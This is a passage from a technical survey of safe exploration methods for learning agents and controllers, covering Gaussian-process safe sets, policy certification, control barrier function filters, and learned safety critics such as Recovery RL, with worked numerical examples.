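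In 525 iterations, the rover safely explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that ignored step 4 and measured the most uncertain safe place was also safe, but it explored only a small part of the area. The rover soon got stuck without the requirement to return, and it drove over the edge of a crater without the safety threshold. A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe action.

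The rover experiment fixed the formula's multiplier at about 1.4 standard deviations instead of using the theorem's intervals. The theorem relies on an older bound with large constants. For γ = 10, δ = 0.01 and 100 measurements, its intervals extend more than 1,500 standard deviations on either side. Fiedler and colleagues point out that conservative bounds can prevent exploration altogether. With the experiment's multiplier, a true value would fall below the interval about 8% of the time if the prior were exactly right. The lower threshold of 25° provided some extra protection. The experiment also certified squares directly from the Gaussian process and used the slope limit only in step 4.

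Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the kernel's settings to make the rover both safe and able to explore. A designer can do this with a stored map, but a rover on an unmapped planet might crash before anyone found the right settings.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the expanding safe set to environments where actions have random results. It too uses a Gaussian process to bound the safety of each state.

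### Learning the dynamics as well

In a continuous system such as a pendulum or a car, the designer often doesn't know exactly where an action leads. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) combines an approximate physical model with a Gaussian process that estimates the model's errors. It defines safety as staying in the region of attraction, the set of states from which the current policy brings the system back to a target, such as a pendulum standing upright.

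The algorithm finds the safe region with a Lyapunov function, which works like height in a bowl with the target at the bottom. If every step from inside a contour leads downhill, the system can never leave the contour and eventually reaches the target. The algorithm starts with a policy that is safe in a small region. On a grid of states, it checks that even the upper confidence bound on the next height is below the current height, by a margin that covers the gaps between grid points. It then looks for a policy with a larger safe contour, takes the most informative measurement inside it, and repeats. In simulation, a pendulum never fell while the algorithm improved its policy.

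The grid restricts this approach to small systems. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum described by angle and speed needs 10,000 grid points, while a car with seven state variables needs 100 trillion. Wendl and colleagues also object that the method requires someone to reset the system at every time step.

### Certifying policies instead of states

*ActSafe* avoids the grid by certifying whole policies. A policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode is at most d. The agent keeps all the dynamics models that fit its data and computes each policy's cost under the worst of them. It may then add a policy to the safe set if

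worst-case cost of a known safe policy + distance between the two policies ≤ d

The distance measures how differently two policies act over an episode, weighted by how much that difference could raise the cost. If the cost limit d is 10 and a known policy has a cost of at most 7, every policy within a distance of 3 of it is safe. The reasoning is the same as for the line of cells, but with policies instead of positions.

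The agent first runs whichever safe policy visits the most uncertain states and actions, then switches to maximising reward. With high probability, it never runs a policy that exceeds the cost limit, and it finishes with nearly the best policy it could have certified. The bound on the number of exploratory episodes grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

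With Gaussian processes, ActSafe stayed within the safety limits for ten exploratory episodes on a pole balanced on a cart, as it did on the pendulum. Two methods that didn't plan for the worst-case cost achieved a higher final reward, but both violated the constraints. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe used an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process. These agents first collected 200,000 steps of data in a warm-up phase with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. Afterwards, they still violated the constraints, but much less often than the other methods did.

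SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, hands control to a backup policy when the predicted cost gets too high. It predicts costs with the average model and adds a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty at each step, rather than searching for the worst model. The proof requires a large penalty. Suppose costs and kernel values are at most 1, there are four state variables, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the discount factor is 0.99 and β is 7.6. Each unit of uncertainty then adds about 22,600 to the predicted cost. An uncertainty of 0.001 in a single step adds more than 22, while the discounted cost of a whole episode can be at most 100. With this penalty, the backup policy would take over almost immediately unless the model was extremely accurate.

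The proof also assumes that, from every state, the backup policy's expected cost is no higher than the best safe policy's. This must hold even in states that the backup policy would never visit by itself, so data from normal operation can't confirm it.

Wendl and colleagues used neural networks in their experiments. In five simulated tasks, they trained the backup policy on slightly wrong dynamics and then let SOOPER learn on the true ones. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five, and its reward was at least as high as that of any other method that stayed within the limit. It also stayed within the limit when it controlled a cart and pole from camera images, and when its backup policy was trained on 2 million recorded transitions.

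### Testing a policy on sampled worlds

Vignola and colleagues replace the worst-case model with M complete dynamics models, drawn at random from the Gaussian process before learning starts. As data arrive, they clip each model to keep it within the confidence bounds. The agent may run a policy only if its expected cost is below a slightly tightened limit in every sampled model. If at least one sample is close enough to the true dynamics, the policy is also safe in the real environment.

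The number of samples needed for this is

M ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − exp(−n × (B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of state variables and exp(−φ) is the probability that a random function from a zero-mean Gaussian process stays close to zero everywhere. The required closeness determines φ. With B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.01, two state variables require about 101,000 samples, and four require about 2.2 billion.

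The experiments used 30 samples. With two state variables and the same values, the formula guarantees only a 0.14% chance that one of them is close enough. Even φ = 3 is optimistic. Suppose an episode has 100 steps with costs of at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the initial safe policy stays 5 below the cost limit. The closest sample must then be within 0.000035 of the true dynamics everywhere, which would make φ far larger. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

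Their agent also explores differently from SOOPER, which adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward and leaves the designer to choose its size. Their agent maximises reward alone, but only among policies whose expected total uncertainty reaches a set threshold. If the most rewarding policy already meets the threshold, the agent uses it. In the theory, learning ends when no safe policy meets the threshold.

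With high probability, every policy the agent runs meets the limit on expected cost, and the final policy is nearly the best that can be reached from the starting policies along a continuous path of safe ones. The agent cannot reach a better policy if unsafe policies separate it from the starting ones.

On the pendulum and the cart and pole, the agent stayed within the limit in every episode, whereas a version that checked only the average model exceeded it on both tasks. These runs drew each transition independently instead of using complete sampled models. According to the paper, its theory doesn't cover this shortcut. A comparison that included complete models drawn before learning also had no violations.

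The method was also tested on the kind of remote-controlled race car that Wendl and colleagues used. A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 real transitions. The agent then improved on that policy over 75 episodes in three training runs, and its average measured cost stayed within the limit. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with tyres, and the limit allowed light contacts. This version used five neural networks, and Vignola and colleagues state that it "does not inherit the GP theorems".

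One reason for using neural networks is that the computation time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so twice as much data takes eight times as long to process. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) uses a faster approximation with error bounds that hold everywhere. With this approximation, a controller that plans several steps ahead can steer towards uncertain regions without breaking its safety constraints, whether or not the system resets between exploration steps.

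### When the kernel is wrong

Suppose the designer of the rover's Gaussian process chooses a length scale of 10 cells when the right value is 2, and uses intervals of two standard deviations. A single measured margin of 1 is then enough to certify the next four cells in each direction. With the correct length scale, it would certify none. If the ground drops away three cells ahead, the rover drives over the edge.

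The measurements don't automatically correct this mistake, because the formula for the variance uses their locations but not their values. A reading far from the prediction leaves the interval just as narrow as one close to it. The designer has to check separately whether new measurements fall inside the predicted intervals, and stop the rover if too many fall outside.

The norm limit B is even harder to choose than the length scale, because engineers rarely know anything that translates into it. According to *PACSBO* (2024), too high a limit makes the agent overly cautious, and too low a limit may let it take unsafe actions. Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants that they know of used a rule of thumb instead of a valid bound, and so lost its theoretical guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025)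 cites experiments in which an invalid limit led to significant violations. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of these algorithms in practice while they depend on a norm limit.

One response is to estimate the norm from data, as PACSBO does. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves that an algorithm which deliberately overestimates the norm is safe with high probability. Any such estimate needs an assumption about places the agent hasn't measured, since a function can be smooth wherever the agent has been and drop sharply somewhere else.

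Fiedler and colleagues' algorithm, LoSBO, instead drops the norm limit and certifies new points with a slope limit alone. It uses the Gaussian process only to decide what to measure next, so a bad kernel can waste measurements but can't cause the algorithm to certify an unsafe point. In their experiments, LoSBO was safe and performed better than existing methods on several classes of functions. The slope limit still has to be correct, but engineers can derive it from physical knowledge more easily than a norm limit. For example, they may know how fast a motor's temperature can rise with its current.

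### Compared with an interval-MDP shield

| | Interval-MDP shield | SafeMDP | Gaussian-process methods that certify policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent learns | Transition probabilities | The safety margin of each state | Continuous dynamics |
| What one observation informs | One state-action pair | All nearby states | All nearby states and actions |
| What the designer can specify | Any temporal-logic safety property, with an allowed risk | A minimum margin in every state, and a way back | A limit on expected total cost per episode |
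| What the guarantee covers | Risk per decision or per episode, if the intervals are right | Every step of the run, with probability 1 − δ | Expected cost in every episode, with high probability |
| What can make it invalid | A missing transition, or probabilities that change | A wrong slope limit, kernel or norm limit | A wrong kernel or norm limit, or an unsafe starting policy |

SafeMDP's guarantee is the strongest of the three because its transitions are deterministic. If its bounds are right, the rover has no accidents. The methods that certify policies limit only the expected cost, so they still allow some accidents. ActSafe and SOOPER also assume that cost changes gradually from state to state, which rules out a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when the robot falls. Vignola and colleagues assume normally distributed noise instead, which smooths out the jump.

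Interval MDPs require weaker assumptions about the environment. A Clopper-Pearson interval for the shortcut requires only that each crossing has the same risk and doesn't depend on the others. But every state-action pair needs its own data, which is impossible in a continuous system unless the designer divides it into cells.

A Gaussian process helps only if the agent can safely measure how close it is to danger. A rover can measure a slope before it becomes too steep to climb. The robot at the junction only finds out whether it fell. A sensible kernel would also give the detour and the shortcut a covariance near zero, so the shortcut would stay closed even after safe trips on the detour. If the robot could measure its grip, and the grip changed gradually from the detour's surface to the shortcut's, it could move onto the shortcut one step at a time.

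## Filtering continuous control while the dynamics are learned

A drone in gusty wind has to correct its thrust dozens of times per second, and it can choose any thrust within a range. Blocking whole actions would be clumsy here, so engineers put a safety filter between the learning agent and the motors. The filter passes on the agent's command if it is safe and otherwise sends the nearest safe command. Most such filters use a control barrier function to decide what is safe. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview, presents these functions as the safety counterpart of the Lyapunov functions that engineers use to prove stability.

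### The barrier condition

The usual model of the system is

rate of change of x = f(x) + g(x) × u

where x is the state, u is the control input, f(x) is how the system moves by itself and g(x) is the effect of the input. A control barrier function h gives each state a number that is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it isn't. In every safe state, at least one available input must satisfy

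rate of change of h ≥ −c × h(x)

where c is a positive rate constant. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, give a more general version, in which any strictly increasing function that is zero at zero can replace c × h.

With c = 1 per second, h may fall by at most 0.5 per second when it is 0.5, by at most 0.1 per second when it is 0.1, and not at all when it is zero. A system that always satisfies this condition can approach the boundary of the safe set but never cross it.

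The rate of change of h is the slope of h times the rate of change of x, so at each moment the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (u − agent's input)²

subject to h′(x) × (f(x) + g(x) × u) ≥ −c × h(x)

The constraint is linear in u and the objective is quadratic, so the problem is a quadratic program. A computer can solve it at every control step, even with several inputs.

Suppose an object's velocity is u + d, where d is an unknown disturbance, and its position x must stay below 1. With h = 1 − x and c = 1, the constraint becomes

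u ≤ 1 − x − d

If the filter's only bounds on d are −0.4 and 0.4, it has to use 0.4, so at position 0.5 it allows inputs up to 0.1. Once data narrow the bounds to 0.05 and 0.15, it allows inputs up to 0.35. If the agent proposes an input of 0.3, the filter reduces it to 0.1 under the old bounds and leaves it unchanged under the new ones.

The bounds also determine how far the agent can go. If the true value of d is 0.1 and the agent keeps pushing forward, the object stops near 0.7 under the old bounds and near 0.95 under the new ones.

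### When the filter has no good answer

The example assumes that the input can be as strong as necessary. If the motor's strongest backward push is −0.3, a disturbance of 0.4 carries the object forward at 0.1 even with the motor in full reverse. Under the old bounds, the optimisation problem has no solution once the object passes 0.9, and no position is safe in the long run. So with this motor and these bounds, 1 − x is not a control barrier function.

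Momentum causes the same difficulty. For a train, a barrier function based on the remaining distance to the end of the track also has to include the stopping distance, as the invariant in the proofs of Feng and colleagues does.

If the problem has no solution, the software still has to send something to the motors. In a simulation of one car following another, Taylor and Ames relax the acceleration limit, which was set for passenger comfort. This doesn't work if the limit is the most the brakes can physically do. Ray and colleagues suggest starting the correction further from the boundary, so that a weaker input is enough.

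The filter also has to run often enough. Suppose it computes an input and holds it for T seconds. The allowed velocity is c × (1 − x), so the object covers c × (1 − x) × T before the next update and stays below 1 only if c × T is less than 1. With c = 10 and an update every 0.2 seconds, an object at 0.5 may move at a velocity of 5 and ends up at 1.5. A condition on the next sampled state avoids this:

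h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state), with η between 0 and 1

This still assumes the command takes effect immediately. If it arrives 0.1 seconds late while the object is moving at 0.5, the object uses up another 0.05 of its margin.

### Shrinking the worst case

The simplest way to adapt the filter is to discard the disturbances that measurements rule out. *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2020) does this with set membership identification. After each measurement, the method keeps only the parameter values in its current set that explain the measurement to within an error D. If the object moves at 0.3 with an input of 0.2, and D is 0.05, the disturbance d must be between 0.05 and 0.15.

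The set can only shrink, so the filter can only become more permissive. The filter stays safe if the true value was in the initial set, D covers all measurement errors, and the unknown parameters are constant and enter the equations linearly. The calculation can run outside the control loop, because a late update leaves the agent more restricted than necessary but still safe.

The method fails badly if the disturbance changes. Suppose the filter has learned that d is at most 0.15, and then stronger wind raises d to 0.4. If the agent pushes as hard as the filter allows, the object is still moving forward at 0.25 when it reaches the limit of 1. The next measurement puts d between 0.35 and 0.45, which does not overlap the old set. As with a shield's intervals, the missing overlap can serve as an alarm, but the alarm helps only if the object still has room to stop.

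An error bound D that is too small can exclude the true value, which has a similar effect even if the wind doesn't change. The filter also requires the velocity. If it estimates velocity from noisy positions, D has to include the error in that estimate.

### Adjusting an estimate while the system moves

Taylor and Ames keep a single estimate of the unknown parameters and update it as the system runs. In the example, their law raises the estimate of d at a constant rate, called the adaptation gain, without using the measured velocity. The filter treats the estimate as the true value and requires that h not decrease, so it allows inputs up to the negative of the estimate.

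This sounds too crude to work, but the theorem shows how fast the estimate has to rise:

adaptation gain ≥ (largest initial error)² / (2 × initial h)

If the object starts 0.5 from the limit, the disturbance estimate starts at zero, and the true disturbance is at most 0.4, the gain must be at least 0.4² / (2 × 0.5) = 0.16. In the worst case, the object first drifts toward the limit at 0.4. After 2.5 seconds, the estimate has reached 0.4 and the filter cancels the drift completely. By then the object has moved 0.5, so it stops at the limit.

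Then the estimate keeps rising, and the filter drives the object backwards. The theorem guarantees only that the system stays safe, not that the estimate approaches the true value or stays bounded. Taylor and Ames therefore make h flat away from the boundary in their car simulation, which switches off the adaptation until the car gets close to the boundary. Lopez and colleagues show that this can make the control input chatter because the constraint keeps switching on and off.

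The ordinary barrier condition, which lets h decrease gradually, does not guarantee safety when combined with Taylor and Ames's adaptation law. They give a counterexample in which the velocity is an unknown constant plus the input, and the position must stay between −1 and 1. The position ends up swinging back and forth past both limits.

Lopez and colleagues make the ordinary condition safe by keeping an extra distance from the boundary:

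margin = (largest possible error)² / (2 × adaptation gain)

If d can be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4, the estimate can be off by as much as 0.8. With a gain of 1, the margin is 0.32, so the object has to stay below 0.68. A higher gain would reduce the margin, but fast adaptation tends to cause trouble in practice. Using data to narrow the range of d is a better way to reduce the margin. Once the range is 0.1 wide, the margin falls to 0.005.

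In simulation, Lopez and colleagues applied the combined method to an aircraft with two unknown aerodynamic parameters and a pitch-rate limit of 50° per second. During a half loop, the data narrowed the ranges of possible values for the two parameters by 63.0% and 90.5%, and the aircraft reached 97.9% of the pitch-rate limit. During a second manoeuvre, which swung the nose up and down by 20°, the ranges narrowed by only 16.5% and 77.3% because this motion provided less information about the parameters.

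The guarantee requires constant parameters, equations of a known form, and a known bound on the initial error. It does not cover outside disturbances such as gusts, which Lopez and colleagues leave to future work.

### Learning the missing part of the model

When the form of the missing dynamics is unknown, a Gaussian process can learn them as a function of the state. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) starts from a rough model and uses a Gaussian process to estimate the model's error. The filter then uses an error k standard deviations worse than the mean prediction. If the mean prediction for d at the current position is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.025, and k is 2, the filter uses 0.15 and allows inputs up to 0.35, as before.

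Cheng and colleagues use the sampled condition with η. They also add a heavily penalized slack variable, the amount by which the filter may miss the barrier condition, so that the problem always has a solution within the actuator limits. If the slack is always zero, their theorem guarantees that the system stays in the safe set with probability 1 − δ. If the slack is sometimes positive but stays below ε throughout the larger set where h is at least −ε/η, the theorem guarantees only that the system stays in that larger set. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the object in the example could reach 1.1.

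Cheng and colleagues write that k = 2 gives 95% confidence, but this applies to a single state, not a whole run. The multiplier of 7.6 from the rover's example covers every state at once. With that multiplier, the filter would have to assume a disturbance of 0.29 and allow inputs only up to 0.21.

Cheng and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated tasks. One was a pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright, with a model that was 40% off in both mass and length. The other was a car in a line of five that had to keep a distance of 2 metres. Filtered agents never left the safe set on either task, whereas almost every car trial without a filter ended in a collision. The filtered pendulum agents also learned faster, because each policy update started from the corrected actions instead of the agent's unsafe proposals. By the end of pendulum training, the filter no longer had to intervene.

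*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, by Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), describes tests on a real quadrotor. The method also uses a Gaussian process to bound the unknown forces, but it computes the safe set from those bounds instead of assuming one. It does this by solving a game like the one behind a robust shield, in which the controller must avoid the floor and ceiling under the worst disturbance those bounds allow. The agent may do anything inside the safe set, and a safe controller takes over at its edge.

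Recomputing the set can take seconds or minutes, which is too slow to respond to a gust of wind. Between updates, the system therefore keeps estimating the probability that the actual disturbance lies within the bounds used to compute the current set. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over early.

The quadrotor started in mid-air with an untrained controller and learned to follow a vertical path near the ground without crashing. In another test, a fan created a disturbance the quadrotor had never encountered. With the check, the quadrotor backed away from the disturbed region, but without it, the quadrotor could hit the ground.

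The check that runs fast enough for a quadrotor in flight covers only its current position. It can show that the safe controller will probably not make the quadrotor less safe there, but not that the quadrotor will stay safe from then on. Showing that requires assessing the whole boundary of a region at once, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points.

### Sudden changes

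The wind around a drone can reverse suddenly, so *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) uses only recent data to choose among models. Its filter keeps a bank of candidate models, each with its own wind, drag and payload. At every step, it ranks them by how well they predicted the last few movements, then enforces the barrier condition for all models within a set tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of zero, the filter uses only the best-fitting model, while a large enough tolerance makes it robust to every model in the bank.

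In simulation, a drone carrying a payload that raised its mass by 30% had to descend through five gates while the wind reversed three times. The filter used 11,341 models and only the last 0.1 seconds of data. AL-Sunni and colleagues compared it with other filters from the same 26 starting points. One of those filters came from *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2022), which extends the method of Lopez and colleagues to systems where the input affects the position only indirectly, as a drone's thrust does.

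| Filter | Runs without a violation | Runs that reached the goal | Runs with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parameters known | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model bank (LBA-CBF) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| High-order robust adaptive | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| Adaptive force estimate (L1) | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Robust, fixed bounds | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% | 0% |

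The robust filter's perfect safety record is worthless here because the filter made the drone climb out of the arena within 0.35 seconds, and the drone never came back.

Every collision under an adaptive filter happened after the optimisation problem became infeasible near an obstacle and the software sent the unfiltered command. The results therefore partly reflect this fallback, not just the filters. A backup policy or a slack variable might have prevented some of the collisions. The comparison also favours the model bank because it included the payload, whereas the three adaptive filters modelled only an outside force.

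AL-Sunni and colleagues also tested the model bank on hardware, with a tolerance of zero. A small Crazyflie drone used 250,000 models to fly past an obstacle while a fan pushed it towards the obstacle. It kept its distance in all eight runs, whereas a filter with a fixed model violated the limit in six of eight. A miniature race car using the model bank completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones, but crashed on both types with the fixed model. None of these tests compared the model bank with another adaptive method.

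The hardware tests did not meet all of the theorem's conditions. At every step, the retained models must include one that is at least as pessimistic as the truth, and some input must satisfy all of them. With a tolerance of zero, only the best-fitting model remains, and it may well be slightly too optimistic. The designer can't calculate the right tolerance in advance, because it depends on the true dynamics, but can raise it to add some margin. In simulation, raising it from zero to 0.05 increased the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm. The drone must also still be able to recover after the dynamics change. If a gust hits when the drone is already too close to a wall, even a perfect estimate of the wind will come too late to prevent a collision.

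Random disturbances call for a limit on probability instead. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tested a filter based on Hoeffding's inequality on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, which had to cross a slippery, slanted ramp at 1 metre per second. The robot consistently slid out of the safe area both without a filter and with one that assumed no disturbance. With the new filter, it succeeded in four of five runs. With so few runs, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the true success rate is 28% to 99%. The filter also needed data from 5,000 earlier steps on the same course.

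### Finding the barrier function

A filter and a robust shield both check each action against the worst dynamics consistent with the data, and become more permissive as the data improve. The filter can use new bounds at the next control step, without resynthesis, as long as h is still a valid barrier function under them. It also doesn't need a list of states, so it suits systems where position and speed vary continuously.

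Shield synthesis computes which states the agent can't reliably escape from, whereas a barrier function has to account for those states already. Cheng and colleagues call the assumption of a valid safe set "significant" and note that computing one is hard. Fisac and colleagues compute one, but the computation required grows so quickly with the number of state variables that they model the quadrotor's vertical flight with just two, altitude and vertical speed.

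For some machines, engineers can derive h from physics. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applied control barrier functions to an F-16 fighter jet. For others, a neural network can learn h. *ORN-CBF* (2025) trained one on synthetic data and used it to steer a ground robot around randomly placed obstacles. The filter ran on board 200 times per second. In ten runs per method, ORN-CBF did significantly better than controllers that plan several steps ahead. But a learned h can be wrong about which states are safe. If h is positive in a state where a crash is unavoidable, the filter will let the robot enter that state even if the dynamics model is perfect.

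*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) learns the dynamics and the barrier function together. Its optimisation treats the actuator limits as fixed and relaxes the learned barrier constraints when the two conflict, so the motors can always carry out the resulting command, but the command is not always safe. The paper lists transfer to hardware as an open problem, along with deadlock, where the robot stops in front of an obstacle and stays there.

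Barrier functions can also express fewer kinds of safety requirement directly, because the basic condition only keeps the system inside a set. Shield synthesis handles the three-second rule for the water tank's valve automatically, but with barrier functions the designer would have to add a timer as a state variable and find a barrier function that accounts for it. Researchers have designed barrier functions for signal temporal logic, a language for requirements with deadlines, but the designer still has to find functions whose conditions the system can satisfy within its input limits.

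Requirements to reach a target are harder still. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Go2 robot had to jump over a gap using a controller designed only for walking. A filter that only prevented failure rarely got the robot across, because staying on the near side is safe. A filter that also required reaching the far side often got it across, but the robot could fall on landing. A third filter, which required the robot to cross and stay safe after landing, succeeded reliably more often than both over 1,000 simulated episodes per filter. The real robot then made the jump with the same filter.

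## Using a learned critic and a recovery policy instead of a computed shield

Shields and safety filters require an engineer to supply something like a transition graph, a kernel or equations of motion. If a robot sees the junction only through a camera, its engineers may have none of these, because nobody can list every image it might receive and what could follow each one. A safety critic doesn't need them, because the agent learns it from examples. The critic is a function, usually a neural network, that predicts the risk of a later violation from the current observation and a proposed action.

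### Training a safety critic

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train their critic to satisfy

risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × average risk(s′, a′)

Here c is 1 if state s is a violation and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the agent takes there. The discount factor γ makes distant violations count for less. The formula is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the possible next states. The episode ends at the first violation, so with γ = 1 the risk is the probability that a violation ever occurs.

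The true average over next states is unknown, so training uses recorded steps. For each step, the training algorithm computes the right-hand side of the equation from what happened, then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this value and the network's prediction. If γ is 0.8 and the data show a robot walking off a ledge, the predicted risk of the last step moves towards 0.8, that of the step before it towards 0.64, and so on back along the path.

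The training data have to include violations. Without them, c is always 0, and a critic that predicts zero risk everywhere fits the data perfectly. A critic trained on a year of trips down the detour, for example, could well predict zero risk for the shortcut too.

The critic's and the computed shield's risk estimates also rest on different assumptions about what the robot will do later. On the route with 20 ledges, the shield allowed every crossing because its risk calculation assumed the robot would be careful afterwards. An accurate critic with γ = 1 predicts the risk of what the robot will actually do. With a 5% threshold, it allows the last crossing, which carries a 4% risk. It blocks the one before because the two together carry a 7.8% risk, and it blocks all earlier ones for the same reason. The risk of the whole episode therefore stays at 4%.

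Discounting can undo this. With γ = 0.5 and one step per crossing, the predicted risk never exceeds 3.9%, so the critic allows all 20 crossings and the robot falls in 56% of episodes. But Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if γ is too high, predicted risk spreads over so much of the environment that the critic barely distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones. With their settings for γ and the threshold, the critic would flag an inevitable crash two to eight steps ahead, depending on the task.

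### Recovery RL step by step

Recovery RL uses the critic to switch between two policies. The task policy only pursues reward, and the recovery policy only tries to reduce the predicted risk. The method works as follows:

1. Collect recorded transitions that include violations. In the navigation tasks, for example, the researchers placed the agent at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle.
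2. Train the critic and the recovery policy on these data.
3. At each step, let the task policy propose an action. If its predicted risk is at most the threshold, carry it out. Otherwise, let the recovery policy choose.
4. Record the result and update the critic and both policies.

In step 4, the task policy learns as if its own proposal had produced the result, even when the recovery policy acted. This reverses the usual rule for post-shields, but it teaches the task policy that risky proposals lead to interruptions. Without this relabelling, the agent kept making the same unsafe proposals and rarely completed its task.

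Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each, and on a surgical robot. The robot had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera.

| Task | Recorded transitions | With a violation | Later violations that the critic had flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | Almost no violations |
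| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | Almost no violations |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83–86% |
| Lifting a block out of a group | 20,000 | 363 | 95–98% |
| The same with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 27–55% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58–72% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

*The ranges cover two kinds of recovery policy, one that plans with a learned model and one that doesn't.*

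The last column separates failures the critic predicted from failures it missed. When the agent toppled a block, the critic had nearly always predicted a violation, but the recovery policy took over too late or couldn't prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor in such cases. On the surgical robot, the critic had rated every action that led to a violation as safe, so a supervisor would not have been called.

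In simulation, the researchers compared Recovery RL with six other methods. One ignored safety, one subtracted a penalty from the reward for each violation, and four used the same critic to train a single policy for both reward and safety. The score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. On the surgical robot, it scored about three times higher than the better of two alternatives, over three runs per method.

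This score can make a poor safety record look good, since 999 successes with 9 violations score the same as 99 successes with none. It also leaves out the violations in the recorded data. The researchers caused these deliberately with simple controllers, so these violations may have done less damage than accidents during learning. But the agent did much worse without the recorded violations. In the block-lifting task, it needed only 1,000 recorded transitions to do well, which would include about 18 violations if they were as frequent as in the full dataset.

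Recovery RL comes with no formal guarantee. Unlike SOOPER, it has to learn its backup policy instead of starting with a safe one.

### Raising the estimate for unfamiliar actions

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, try to make the critic err on the side of caution. They add a term to the training loss:

α × (average predicted risk of recorded actions − average predicted risk of the current policy's actions)

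Minimising this raises the estimate for actions that the policy favours and lowers it for actions that are common in the data. If the critic were a table with a separate entry for each action, the result would be

estimate = right-hand side of the Bellman equation + α × (policy's share / data's share − 1)

Suppose the shortcut makes up 10% of the robot's recorded choices at the junction, but the current policy takes it 20% of the time. With α at 0.5, as in the experiments, the shortcut's estimated risk rises by 0.5, which is enough to block it. The detour's estimated risk falls by about 0.06.

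Unlike a robust shield's caution, this increase depends on how far the policy has moved away from the data, so it is the same after ten recorded crossings as after 10,000 if the shares are the same. If the policy hasn't changed, there is no increase, however little data there are. An action missing from the data gets the largest increase, up to the cap of 1 on the critic's output, if the policy sometimes proposes it during training.

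Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one with a predicted risk of at most

threshold = (1 − γ) × (allowed risk − recent failure rate)

With γ = 0.99, an allowed risk of 5% and a recent failure rate of 2%, the threshold is 0.0003. If the recent failure rate is above the allowed risk, the threshold is negative and no estimate of zero or more can pass. The agent then takes the action with the lowest estimate, even if that estimate is high.

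### What the bound on failures requires

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after every policy update, with high probability,

failure probability ≤ allowed risk + sampling error − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × e / (1 − γ)²

Δ is the critic's average overestimate of how much the new policy's actions add to the risk. δ limits how much one update can change the policy. e is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state, which the paper takes to be at most 2. The proof also assumes that every action the agent takes passes the threshold.

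With the paper's settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 2,800. Δ would have to be at least 28 to cancel it, but it cannot exceed 2 because all risks lie between 0 and 1. The theorem's upper bound on a probability is therefore above 2,600, which is vacuous because a probability never exceeds 1. Even with the largest possible overestimate, Δ = 2, δ would have to be about 200 times smaller for the bound to reach the allowed risk.

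The assumption about the threshold also fails whenever the agent has to take the least bad of its 100 actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate. They also write that an agent that learns about failure only from a yes-or-no signal must fail a few times, so it can't avoid failure entirely without earlier data.

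The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. The five simulated tasks were steering a point around traps, steering a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, pushing a block without leaving a marked area, and making a four-legged robot walk without falling. The walking robot started with a controller that could already stand. The experiments compared the method with an ordinary learner, the same learner with a penalty for failures, a method called constrained policy optimization, and a critic that measured its uncertainty with 20 networks.

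Over four runs per task, the conservative critic reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better rewards. The paper plots the failures without listing totals. Even with the allowed risk set to zero, agents failed quite often at first, but rarely after about 500 episodes. In the car task, 1,000 examples labelled by hand as safe or unsafe reduced failures considerably.

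### Simulating the future in a learned model

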